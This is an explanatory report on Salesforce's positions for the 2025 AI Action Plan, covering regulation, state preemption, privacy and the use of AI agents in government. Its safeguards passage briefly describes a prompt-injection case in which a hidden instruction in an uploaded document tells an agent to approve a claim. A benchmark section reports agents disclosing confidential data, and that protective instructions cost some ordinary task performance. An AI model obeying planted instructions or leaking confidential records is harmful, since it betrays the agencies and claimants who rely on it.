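# Salesforce's response to the 2025 White House request for information on the AI Action Plan

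## What did the White House ask for, and what did Salesforce send?

In early 2025, Salesforce sent a policy submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was collecting views for the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's statement of AI policy. Salesforce was responding to a request for information (RFI), a government notice that invites the public to send views and binds neither the government nor those who reply. Salesforce is an American company that sells business software and AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. The White House published the plan that July.

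### The request

On taking office on 20 January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, in which Joe Biden had set out federal policy on safe and trustworthy AI in October 2023. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It made American dominance in AI the stated aim of policy and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan to achieve it. The National Security Advisor, the president's science adviser, and the White House "czar" who coordinated policy on AI and cryptocurrency led the work.

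On 6 February, OSTP asked for public comment through a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. The National Science Foundation published the notice, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), and the coordination office of NITRD, a federal programme for computing research, collected the replies. OSTP asked which policy actions deserved the highest priority and encouraged respondents to propose concrete ones. It also wrote that Biden's order had hampered private companies with burdensome requirements, and named preventing such requirements as one purpose of the plan. This framing favoured companies that wanted lighter rules, because groups that wanted stricter ones had to dispute the premise.

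OSTP suggested about twenty topics and let respondents raise others. Some concerned chips, data centres and energy use. Others concerned model development, including open-source development and ways to explain and check models' outputs. The topics closest to Salesforce's business software work were the use of AI by companies and government, data privacy and security over the life of a system, regulation and governance, technical standards, and procurement. The list also included cybersecurity, defence, research, education, competition, intellectual property, international collaboration and export controls. Neither AI agents nor state AI laws were listed separately, though respondents could discuss agents under "application and use" and state laws under regulation.

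Respondents had a little over five weeks, until 15 March. Each institution could send one response of at most 15 pages, in at least 12-point type. It had to give its name and include a set statement that the document held nothing confidential and that the government could reuse its contents "without attribution". Companies therefore knew that competitors, customers and state legislators might read their filings. It is hard to establish whether a company influenced the Action Plan, even where a passage resembles its request, because the government had no duty to credit its sources and many others may have asked for the same thing.

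### The responses

On 24 April the government released 10,068 responses. NITRD had already removed duplicates and submissions that did not address the request, and had worked to remove proprietary, copyrighted and sensitive personal material from the rest.

Five days later the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis of the responses. By IFP's count, individuals sent 9,313 of them, about 93%. Around 95% of those were about AI and copyright, many about the effect on artists, and more than 90% were very short and negative, with no substantive policy proposal. Roughly 40% of the individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. IFP identified 721 responses from organisations as the most likely to contain substantive policy ideas, which leaves 34 responses in neither group. Salesforce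 was therefore competing for officials' attention mainly with about 720 other responses.

IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the responses and grouped them under 20 topics, sometimes placing one under several. The most common topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. Infrastructure had 1,129 recommendations, compared with 476 on government purchases of AI and 194 on export controls. Around 12% of the recommendations were aimed at the Department of Commerce, more than at any other agency.

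A second analysis of the same ten thousand responses gives some idea of how far to trust a machine's reading of them. In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) compared the labels that two language models gave the responses. The models agreed about 99% of the time on what kind of institution had written and about 85% of the time on the writer's general outlook on AI. The researchers then ran the cheaper model on the full set and corrected some mistakes by hand, including a Microsoft engineer's personal comment that the model had attributed to Microsoft. The counts of who wrote are therefore more reliable than the counts of what they wanted, and the same caution probably applies to IFP's 4,784 recommendations.

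### Salesforce and enterprise AI

Salesforce's main business is customer relationship management software, which a company's sales, service and marketing staff use to keep track of the people they deal with. Agentforce is its product for building AI agents on top of that software. MarTech's *Salesforce Agentforce* describes it as a platform layer where a business builds an agent and connects it to the business's own data, and the agent uses a large language model to work out its replies. Unlike earlier chatbots, which gave scripted answers to common questions, an agent can handle questions that nobody scripted. Salesforce maintains that businesses can trust its agents to act on their own. In October 2025, seven months after the RFI closed, Salesforce (2025) released a later version, Agentforce 360, which it markets as a single system for human employees and AI agents.

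AI policy commonly distinguishes developers, the companies that build AI systems, from deployers, the organisations that use them. Salesforce is a developer whose customers are deployers, and much of its policy work concerns that relationship.

Suppose a bank uses an Agentforce agent to answer its customers. Salesforce supplies the platform and its built-in safeguards. The bank connects its account records and fee schedule, writes the agent's instructions, and decides whether the agent may also take actions such as canceling a lost card. When a customer asks about an unfamiliar charge, the agent looks up the account, finds the matching fee, has the language model draft an explanation, and either sends it or passes the conversation to a member of staff.

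If the explanation is wrong, the cause could be the language model, Salesforce's software, an outdated fee schedule that the bank loaded, or the bank's decision to let an agent handle fee disputes. Salesforce can test its platform for errors that any customer might run into, but it cannot know every way customers will use it. The company took roughly this position a month after the RFI deadline in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure that the OECD publishes. Salesforce wrote that because customers tailor AI systems and use them in many contexts, the most effective approach is for developers to assess the harms they can reasonably foresee. Salesforce also has views on how the law should divide duties between developers and customers.

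The same example helps with the other distinction that Salesforce draws, between enterprise AI and consumer AI. Enterprise AI is AI sold to organisations for use in their own work, as opposed to AI offered directly to consumers. Salesforce devoted a white paper to the difference in May 2024, *Shaping the Future: A Policy Framework for Trusted Enterprise AI*, and summed up the argument in Salesforce's *Enterprise AI Needs a Nuanced Policy Approach* (2024). It named five points of difference:

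- **Audience.** Businesses get a system designed for business settings, whereas anyone can use a consumer chatbot for almost anything.
- **Context.** The bank's agent handles a narrow range of questions about accounts. Salesforce considers the broader contexts of consumer AI more prone to misuse and harm.
- **Data.** The agent works from curated records that the bank has agreed to provide, which in Salesforce's view limits invented answers. Consumer systems may draw on a much wider range of sources.
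- **Privacy, security and accuracy.** A vendor that lets a bank down loses reputation and business, so it has a commercial reason to add safeguards.
- **Contract.** The bank can negotiate protections and review them regularly. A consumer learns what data the company will collect and has no chance to bargain.

The bank example also shows a weakness in the argument. The person typing the question is a consumer who has no contract with Salesforce, had no part in choosing the agent and cannot negotiate its terms. Most of the five points describe dealings between Salesforce and the bank, and they protect the consumer only where her interests match the bank's.

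Salesforce's *Trusted AI Impact Report* calls the stakes "significantly higher" in enterprise AI than in consumer AI, because an enterprise system can affect a whole organisation, its employees and its customers, while consumer AI typically affects individuals. That is hard to reconcile with using the distinction to justify lighter rules for enterprise AI as a class. It fits better with risk-based regulation, which Salesforce also says it supports, where the rules depend on how much harm a particular use of AI could do. Under that approach, the agent that explains a fee and an agent that turns down a mortgage would face different rules, even if the same bank ran both on the same platform.

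### The filing as a document

Salesforce certainly filed a response. Carvão and colleagues read 45 responses in depth, including those of 16 "Big Tech" companies, and they list Salesforce as one of the 16. Their category is broad, covering Adobe, Uber and Verizon as well as Google and Microsoft. They quote many of the other companies at length but don't quote Salesforce.

The official copies are on NITRD's website, in a table that lists each document's number, respondent and file name. One example is *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), from AI 2030, an international initiative on the responsible use of AI. It has a cover page with the date and the required statement, followed by an introduction to AI 2030 and recommendations under numbered headings. The file is named AI2030-AI-RFI-2025.pdf, and the name of Salesforce's file may follow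 the same pattern.

The text of Salesforce's filing was not available for this report. The RFI limited responses to 15 pages and set a deadline of 15 March, but the filing's exact date, length, signatory and order of headings are unconfirmed. The positions described here on regulation, privacy, agents and government use come from other papers Salesforce issued in 2024 and 2025. The main ones are its 2024 white paper on enterprise AI, its April 2025 transparency report, and a white paper on AI agents for governments, which it introduced in a post on its website.

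These are reasonable substitutes because Salesforce was still putting its 2024 arguments to lawmakers in the year of the filing. Its 2025 statement in the German parliament's lobby register cited the enterprise AI paper and a position paper called *Shaping Public Policies for Trusted AI Agents*. But Salesforce wrote those papers for governments in general. The filing went to one administration, which had just said it disliked burdensome rules, and Salesforce may well have changed its emphasis or left things out. The papers are therefore good evidence of what the company wanted at the time, but weaker evidence of what it told OSTP.

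### The Action Plan

The 180 days ran out on 22 July 2025, and the White House published the plan the next day. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), also titled "Winning the Race", has three parts: one on speeding up AI innovation, one on building infrastructure such as data centres and their power supply, and one on international diplomacy and security. Mottram (2025) notes in *Trump's 'America-First' AI Action Plan will accelerate innovation. Ready?* that the plan is 28 pages long. Three executive orders accompanied it. One aimed to speed up the construction of data centres and another to promote exports of American AI. The third required any large language model that the federal government uses to be "ideologically neutral", which affects companies that sell AI to federal agencies. The plan consists largely of recommended actions for federal agencies and does not itself change the law.

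## What did Salesforce want from AI regulation, state laws and privacy law?

Salesforce wanted a comprehensive privacy law and risk-based regulation of AI that places most duties on the organisation that decides how the AI is used. Salesforce (2025) set out these positions in its 2024 white paper on enterprise AI and returned to them in its later paper on AI agents. Its view of state laws is less clear. It did not ask in either paper for federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter.

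### High-risk uses and the duties that follow

In 2024 Salesforce asked lawmakers to define high-risk AI narrowly. Its list covered physical danger, for example where AI helps run energy, transport or water systems. It also covered economic decisions, including automated decisions about who is eligible for credit, a job, a school place or public assistance, and government decisions in policing, criminal justice, migration and asylum. The last two items were effects on democracy, such as disinformation at scale, and violations of internationally recognised human rights. These work less well as legal tests because they describe harms without specifying which uses cause them. For example, a company knows before launch whether its product decides who gets a loan, but it may not know whether somebody will use the product to spread disinformation.

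Salesforce proposed adding a third legal role, the "distributor", to those of developer and deployer. A distributor builds another company's AI system into its own product without substantially changing it, as Salesforce does when it connects customers to other companies' language models. Under the proposal, developers would document a system's limits and proper use, and distributors would disclose how they govern data. Deployers would have most of the other duties, including assessing the model and informing the people who use it. Salesforce's reason was again that the customer controls the tool's use and data. This is persuasive when a customer misuses the tool, but less so when the fault lies in a model that the customer cannot inspect. The proposal also benefits Salesforce, because its customers would have more of the duties.

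A retailer might run two agents on Salesforce's platform, one to draft marketing emails and one to screen job applicants. The email agent is not on the high-risk list. Salesforce would supply its documentation, and the retailer would label the emails if they looked like human work. The screening agent is high-risk if it determines who is eligible for a job. The retailer would then have to tell applicants that an AI tool was processing their data, publish the model's decision-making framework, and have a person make the final decision. Salesforce's own legal duties would hardly differ between the two agents, but its contracts do treat them differently. Salesforce says in a disclosure to the OECD that its acceptable use policy addresses automated decisions with legal effects.

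Much depends on what counts as "automated". If an AI agent ranks 400 job applicants and a recruiter interviews the top 20, the recruiter has formally made every decision, but the other 380 lost their chance largely because of the ranking. Salesforce wanted deployers to encourage reviewers to look beyond the system's recommendation, but it didn't propose a way to check whether reviewers had done so.

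In its paper on agents, Salesforce kept the risk-based approach and the documentation duty. It also proposed assigning duties according to what each company knows and controls. A platform provider such as Salesforce might then recommend and evaluate responsible configurations, a more active role than the 2024 list gave it.

Other requests became weaker. In 2024 Salesforce wanted labels on AI output that appears to be human work. In the later paper it wanted them only on content that AI both creates and delivers autonomously, so a marketing email that an agent drafts and an employee sends would no longer need one. Salesforce also left out its 2024 proposals to have a human make the final decision in high-risk cases and to publish a decision-making framework. It referred readers back to the 2024 paper, so it may not have abandoned either. But requiring a human to make the final decision is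 awkward for a company that markets its agents as able to act alone.

Salesforce mostly referred to "policy frameworks", without saying whether it meant new statutes or new uses of existing ones. Some of its requests imply binding rules. For example, it said frameworks should require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI agent. It did not propose a new regulator.

### State laws and Colorado's AI Act

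Colorado's experience shows what a company like Salesforce stands to gain or lose from preemption. In 2024 the state passed SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as a landmark law against algorithmic discrimination. The act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination, so both Salesforce and the retailer in the example would have had duties under it.

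Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it, and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it in April 2026. On 14 May, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended after the lawsuit. But on 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still treated 1 January as the compliance date, and businesses would be unwise to count on a delay.

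Colorado's new law divides duties much as Salesforce had proposed. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reported in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data. Deployers must keep records, notify consumers and explain adverse decisions within 30 days. Developers and deployers share liability for discriminatory decisions according to fault, but the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. Individuals cannot sue under the law itself. The state attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation. The law is very different from the kind of rule that Salesforce's papers argue against, though this does not show that Salesforce influenced Colorado.

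California's rules on automated decisions, which it issued under its privacy law, take effect on the same day. For the retailer's screening agent, the two states' rules and Salesforce's 2024 proposal compare as follows:

| | Salesforce's 2024 proposal | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the rules apply** | AI makes an automated decision on eligibility for a job | AI output has more than a trivial influence on the decision and affects the outcome | AI output substantially replaces human decision-making |
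| **What applicants learn** | That an AI tool is processing their data, and how the model decides | That the employer uses AI, with an explanation if they are rejected | How the system works and what their rights are, before it processes their data |
| **Human involvement** | A person takes the final decision | A rejected applicant can ask for human review | The employer offers an opt-out or a human appeal, with an exception for some hiring tools |

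Zweifel-Keegan explains that California exempts a decision if the human reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The recruiter with the ranked list could therefore be exempt in California, but Colorado would still cover the decision if the ranking affected who got an interview. Salesforce's proposal is stricter than Colorado's law in one respect, because it would put a person in charge of every high-risk decision without an applicant having to complain first.

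Businesses base their case for preemption on these differences. The retailer has to assess one hiring tool under two tests and prepare two sets of notices, and other states are adding their own requirements. Since October 2026, for example, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in formal layoff notices whether AI played a part, as Mills reported. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, made the argument for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. He objected that Colorado's draft rules differ unnecessarily from comparable federal and state rules, and asked for at least twelve months to comply once the final rules are out. He also complained that Colorado had not published a quantitative estimate of compliance costs. Without one, it is hard to judge whether the savings from a single rule would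 justify giving up what the state rules provide.

The main objection to preemption is that it can remove those protections without replacing them. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies Not People* that states have protected their residents because the federal government failed to act. If Congress displaced Colorado's law without a substitute, the rejected applicant would lose the notice, the explanation and the right to ask for human review. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, but she might never learn that an AI system had ranked her. The cost argument does not answer this objection, because it supports having a single rule but has no bearing on how strong that rule should be.

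### Privacy law

Salesforce's request for a federal privacy law is older and more definite than anything it has published on preemption. In an interview on its website, Salesforce (2023) called privacy a fundamental human right that should not depend on a person's zip code. Hugh Gamble, who led its federal lobbying, said the company had championed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which stalled in Congress in 2022. In April 2024, two committee chairs released a draft successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. Salesforce welcomed it and wrote that AI made a federal law even more necessary.

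Gamble also complained that the lack of a federal law encouraged states to pass their own, leaving companies to comply with varying laws. Both bills would have overridden many state privacy laws and created national rights in their place. Salesforce's support for the bills is the best available evidence of its views on preemption, and suggests it was willing to let a substantive federal standard override state laws. That support does not show that Salesforce would back preemption of AI laws without such a standard.

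A cautious company may refuse to connect its records about people to an AI agent if the law is unclear. Gamble argued that a lack of rules could deter these customers from adopting AI. Privacy law can also regulate AI directly. The 2022 bill would have regulated some AI through its provisions on assessing algorithms. TechFreedom's *Public Comment on Privacy Working Group Request for Information* (2025) quotes a House working group on privacy, which observed in 2025 that most comprehensive state privacy laws already regulate AI through requirements on automated decisions.

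Privacy law also affects how much responsibility Salesforce bears. Many privacy laws distinguish the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the hiring example, the retailer is the controller and Salesforce is mainly a processor. Salesforce warned that AI laws could blur this distinction by making processors monitor or modify their customers' data. That would give more companies access to personal information and attackers more ways to reach it. The security concern is reasonable, but the distinction also spares Salesforce from having to look for problems in its customers' data.

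Salesforce supported comprehensive privacy protection in both white papers, but put more emphasis on using data in the second. In 2024 it called a comprehensive data protection law "foundational to responsible AI" and wanted companies to keep personal data only for its original purpose and only as long as they needed it. In the agents paper it asked for "predictable and proportional" privacy laws that facilitate productive uses of data, including personal data, and did not repeat the limits on retention and purpose. This may be because agents are more useful when they can draw on more records.

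### Federal action on state laws, 2025 to 2026

The federal government moved towards preemption, but on different terms from the privacy bills that Salesforce had supported. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In the Action Plan, published three weeks later, the White House took a less direct approach, recommending that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding, and limit the money where those rules might make it less effective. It added that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation.

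In December 2025 Trump went further with an executive order that criticised Colorado's law by name. According to *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework*, a briefing by the law firm MoFo, the order provided for an AI Litigation Task Force to identify and, where appropriate, challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The task force, which sits in the Justice Department, can sue states but cannot repeal their laws. The order also directed officials to draft recommendations for Congress.

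The White House published those recommendations in March 2026 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would keep their general laws, including those on fraud and consumer protection, and their control over zoning and their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it.

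Screening job applicants is lawful without AI, so if Congress adopted the last of these limits, Colorado's notice and review requirements would survive only if they did not count as an undue burden. Colorado's general discrimination law would stand. The limit on developers' liability partly matches Salesforce's view that responsibility should follow control. But Salesforce's 2024 paper also proposed a category of high-risk uses and duties for deployers, and the White House proposed nothing comparable. It wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors and recommended against creating a new federal rulemaking body. Its privacy proposals dealt mainly with children, and it did not ask for the comprehensive privacy law that Salesforce had sought for years.

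Such a thin federal standard could also be a problem for business. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out in *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026) that a company can demonstrate good governance by meeting defined requirements. Doing so is harder under a federal minimum with no technical specifications. Salesforce's customers include banks, hospitals and government bodies that expect proof from their suppliers, so fewer rules would not necessarily mean less work.

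Members of Congress have since tried other combinations. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). One safety group criticised it for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the preemption applies to laws on AI development, which might leave states free to regulate how employers use hiring tools. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The Senate draft offers more in exchange for preemption, but it mostly addresses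 the risks of powerful models and does less about decisions on jobs or credit.

By early December, Congress had not passed a law broadly preempting state AI laws. Smith (2026) expects the state patchwork to outlast the November midterm elections, although the results could bring a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). States also still set most general privacy law. Salesforce and its customers therefore face the January deadlines in Colorado and California without a federal preemption law or a federal privacy law, which might have simplified compliance.

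### Benioff on responsibility and lawsuits

Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, took a looser position on regulation in a September 2026 interview with Fortune than the company had in its papers. The article's headline, which said the AI industry should regulate itself or get sued, was blunter than what he said. Herrera (2026), in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*, reported that Benioff wanted companies held responsible for their technology "before people are hurt" and thought much of that responsibility lay with the companies themselves. He declined to say whether governments should regulate AI companies. He suggested product liability law as one way to hold them accountable, much as carmakers are liable when a vehicle malfunctions.

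Salesforce's chief executive was asked about new AI laws the same week. He called it "a very fluid moment" and said "we already have regulations around the models", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026). He was speaking at Salesforce's annual conference, where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing the dangers of frontier models. His remarks were mostly about the companies that build those models, and they do not withdraw Salesforce's proposals on hiring or credit. But he would not say whether he wanted government regulation at all, whereas in 2024 the company had asked for specific duties that apply before anyone suffers harm.

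Liability law would be a poor substitute for those duties in the hiring example. American product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, so a rejected applicant would probably have to rely on discrimination law, and she would first need to know that the employer had used AI. Product liability is also largely state law. The White House would let states keep their general laws but stop them from penalising developers for what third parties do with their models. Which of the lawsuits Benioff has in mind would be possible therefore depends partly on how Congress writes preemption.

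## What did Salesforce say about AI agents and government use of AI?

In its papers from early 2025, Salesforce described a trusted AI agent as one that hands difficult work to people, relies on the organisation's own data, and meets high standards of privacy, security and accuracy. It urged governments to adopt such agents and train their staff to work with them. Salesforce sells these agents, and federal agencies already used its software widely.

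### Safeguards for a trusted agent

Salesforce introduced its white paper on agents on 6 February 2025, the day OSTP asked for comments. The accompanying post, *AI Agents Are a Door to Economic Growth; Policymakers Hold the Key* (2025), lists nine considerations for policymakers. Some concern the agent, such as its reliability and resistance to attacks, while others concern the organisation that uses it, which needs trained staff, ethical guidelines and a clear decision about who is responsible for the agent. Salesforce also wanted common standards for agents that deal with other agents.

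In FedScoop's *With FedRAMP High accreditation, Salesforce brings agentic AI*, Paul Tatum, an executive in Salesforce's public sector business, suggested using an AI agent to help review benefits claims. The agent would compare the application with the agency's policy and recommend a decision, and an official would make the final one. This example illustrates the main safeguards, which Salesforce explained in its *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025).

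Suppose a veteran applies for a pension that depends on income. An AI agent first checks that the request is on a topic the agency allows it to handle, and passes anything else to staff. It then retrieves the veteran's records and the relevant policy and includes them in its instructions to the language model. This step, called grounding, makes the model rely more on the agency's documents and less on its training. The model drafts a recommendation and cites its sources. An official reads the recommendation and decides, and a log records what the agent did, why, and with which data.

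Grounding only works if the documents are right. If the agency raised the income limit last month but left the old page in its library, the agent could recommend a refusal based on that page, and an official who checked the citation would find that it supported the recommendation. In an interview with FedScoop, Tatum called agencies' data "super clean". He also said that agencies' policies are long, complicated and frequently updated, and gave this as his reason for using agents. Those features also make outdated documents more likely.

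Handing decisions to a person also has limits. Salesforce builds pauses into some tasks so that a person can approve sensitive steps, but it acknowledges the risk of automation bias, where people accept an AI system's output without checking it. Salesforce also reviewed an agent that writes sales emails and delays sending them so that managers can read them first. It found that the records were scattered across individual customer files, which made it hard to oversee the emails as a whole, and it was still developing dashboards to fix this. A benefits office with thousands of claims could have the same problem, especially if it bought the agent because it was short of staff.

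Salesforce says the outside companies whose language models it uses do not keep the text it sends them. It can also mask personal details before sending the text, but according to a footnote in the impact report, masking is disabled for agents. The veteran's details could therefore reach an outside model unmasked. Salesforce also tries to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a fraudulent applicant might upload a document with a hidden instruction to approve the claim.

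Salesforce wanted the law to require only some of this. Besides risk-based duties, its clearest request was for a rule that companies tell people when they are dealing with an AI agent. Salesforce's contracts already require its customers to do so. It left ethical guidelines to the companies that use agents. It said a good agent needs handovers and testing, but did not propose a legal standard for either.

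The disclosure rule might not help the veteran, who deals with an official and may never exchange messages with the agent. In 2024, Salesforce proposed notice and a human decision for high-risk cases such as this one, and those would protect the veteran better.

### The case for using agents in government

Salesforce was most specific about staff training, saying employees would need to learn how to configure agents, give them tasks and oversee their work. It also asked for high standards of data privacy and security. In its post on the white paper, Salesforce called for policies that "pave the way" for responsible use but made no specific request about procurement or security approval. The software industry group BSA (2025) asked the administration more directly to streamline agencies' adoption of AI.

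Salesforce made more detailed requests in Australia. In *Agents*, an InnovationAus article produced in partnership with Salesforce, the company's regional head of government affairs called for a government chief AI officer, an Office of Artificial Intelligence and more public-private partnerships to retrain workers. US federal agencies already had chief AI officers.

Salesforce's main argument for agents was that they would give people faster service at any hour. In June 2025, Salesforce wrote that government staff had to resolve almost 90% of the public's issues manually, and that slow services harmed communities, for example when veterans waited for benefits. It put the possible productivity gains for the federal government at up to $1 trillion. For comparison, the federal government spends about $7 trillion a year. Salesforce also cited its own survey, in which 90% of respondents were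 open to using AI agents to deal with government.

Delays cause harm, and an agent that gathers records and finds the relevant rules could shorten the veteran's wait even if an official still decides the claim. But the figures are weak evidence for this. People who would use an agent to find information at midnight may not want one to assess their pension claim. A later survey reported by MeriTalk found that 85% of government leaders believed AI was significantly improving productivity, but Salesforce sponsored the survey. None of these figures shows that an agency decided claims faster or made fewer mistakes.

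Salesforce has a direct commercial interest in government use of AI agents. FedScoop described its software as among the federal government's most widely licensed, and the company was adding agents to the platform that agencies already used, so it would be an obvious supplier for any agency that took its advice. This is a reason to look for evidence beyond Salesforce's marketing, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

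### Evidence on whether agents deserve trust

Salesforce had already made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in September 2023, covering AI safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined how well 16 companies had kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreed about 76% of the time, and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

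Salesforce met 15 of the 30 indicators, or 50%. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Four of Salesforce's 15 points were for ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, and many companies earned those points by default because they don't make models that generate audio or images. Salesforce scored zero on the commitments to red-team its systems (attack them to find weaknesses), protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and encourage outsiders to report flaws.

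A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The score on model weights matters least, since Salesforce's customers often use other companies' models, and Wang and colleagues questioned whether that commitment suited companies that mostly don't develop models. The score on outside reporting is more informative. Salesforce had cited its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report security flaws, but had not specified that it covered its AI systems. Timing may partly explain the red-teaming score, because Salesforce's impact report, which mentions red-teaming, came out two months after the cut-off.

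In May 2025, Salesforce researchers tested agents more directly in *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025). They filled two copies of Salesforce's software with invented records, one for a company that sells to businesses and one for a company that sells to consumers. They then gave agents 19 kinds of task in sales, customer service and pricing, using nine different language models. In one version of the test, the agent received the whole request at once. In the other, a simulated user revealed the details gradually, so the agent had to ask for what was missing.

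The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58% at the consumer company and 54% at the business company when it received the whole request. When it had to ask questions, its scores fell to 30% and 35%. The researchers examined 20 of its failures in these conversations, and in nine of them the agent had not collected all the information it needed. An agent handling a pension claim with a missing document would also need to ask for what was missing.

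The model did much better on routine workflows, scoring at least 83% when it had the full request. The tasks most like a benefits claim involved checking a case against company rules, and no model scored above about 43% on them. A month later, Tatum told FedScoop that agents were "extremely good" at helping with recommendations on benefits claims. The benchmark doesn't disprove this, because it tested general-purpose agents not set up for a particular agency. But FedScoop's article gave no test results to support his statement.

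Huang and colleagues also asked the agents for confidential information, such as other customers' details and internal company procedures. With standard instructions, every model refused less than 3% of these requests. When the researchers added an instruction to protect confidential information, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24% of single requests, but its score on ordinary customer questions fell from 39% to 33%.

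Salesforce says its platform also restricts which records an agent can open. In a real deployment, that could stop the agent from revealing another veteran's file. It would help less with information the agent needs for its work but should not disclose, such as the agency's internal rules for spotting fraud.

Newer systems do better. In October 2026, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), another Salesforce benchmark, tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in which the agent often had to change records as well as reply. Success rates ranged from 64% to 84%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average of 56%. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the gap between their results is not an exact measure of progress.

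In the 2026 test, an agent failed a task if it missed any requirement. One agent gave a satisfactory reply and took the right steps in the right order, but processed a $15.50 purchase twice. The error appeared only in the customer's loyalty points, which had doubled. For four of the systems, grading the reply alone would have raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points. A government agency that judged its AI agents only by their conversations would miss such errors.

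Some tasks explicitly prohibited certain actions, such as using another customer's identifiers. The systems obeyed these prohibitions in 91% of trials but completed the whole task correctly in only 67%, so an agent can obey the prohibitions and still mishandle a claim. On tasks without prohibitions, the systems were correct in 82% of trials.

Consistency was also a problem. Over three rounds, the best system averaged 86%, but it completed only 78% of the tasks correctly in all three. Two veterans in the same position might get different recommendations, and an official who saw only one of their files would have no reason to suspect this.

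### Federal sales since the filing

On 4 June 2025, Salesforce (2025) announced that Agentforce had received FedRAMP High authorisation. FedRAMP is the US government's security approval programme for cloud services, and the High level allows agencies to process and store highly sensitive data on the platform, according to Washington Technology's *Salesforce’s AI agents receive FedRAMP high authorization* (2025). Amazon, Google and ServiceNow had announced their own authorisations in the preceding months. The approval is only partial evidence that an agent can be trusted, because FedRAMP assesses how well a service protects data, not whether an agent applies a pension rule correctly.

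The authorisation came seven weeks before the Action Plan, so the plan cannot have caused it. The plan supported wider use of AI by agencies. It recommended a shared set of procurement tools, and access to language models and training for federal employees whose work could benefit. Anthropic praised the focus on federal adoption in a statement in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, agreed a discount with Salesforce on the company's messaging product, Slack, according to Stocktwits' *GSA Partners With Salesforce To Offer Slack Discounts To Federal Agencies*.

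In August 2025 Salesforce launched Agentforce for Public Sector, with ready-made agents and tools for building others. Salesforce said the agents could answer common questions from the public and process licence renewals autonomously (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The licence example goes further than the benefits example, in which the agent only makes a recommendation.

Government adoption of Salesforce's AI agents was slower than the company's marketing suggested. *Salesforce pitches AI agents as the government sheds staff* (Washington Technology, October 2025) reported that no agency had Salesforce-powered agents in regular use for real work. At Salesforce's annual conference that month, an executive had predicted that government would use agents more than any other industry. The company was presenting them as a way to fill gaps while the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. If those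 cuts also left fewer officials to review claims, they would weaken the human check that Salesforce's idea of trust depends on.

On 11 December 2025, Salesforce (2025) announced that the Department of Transportation would expand its use of the company's software and add AI agents. The department was already using Salesforce to share safety data between states. The announcement shows that a large agency was willing to buy agents, but it is not evidence of how well they work. In 2026, Tatum told MeriTalk that he expected government use of agents to accelerate significantly within twelve months.

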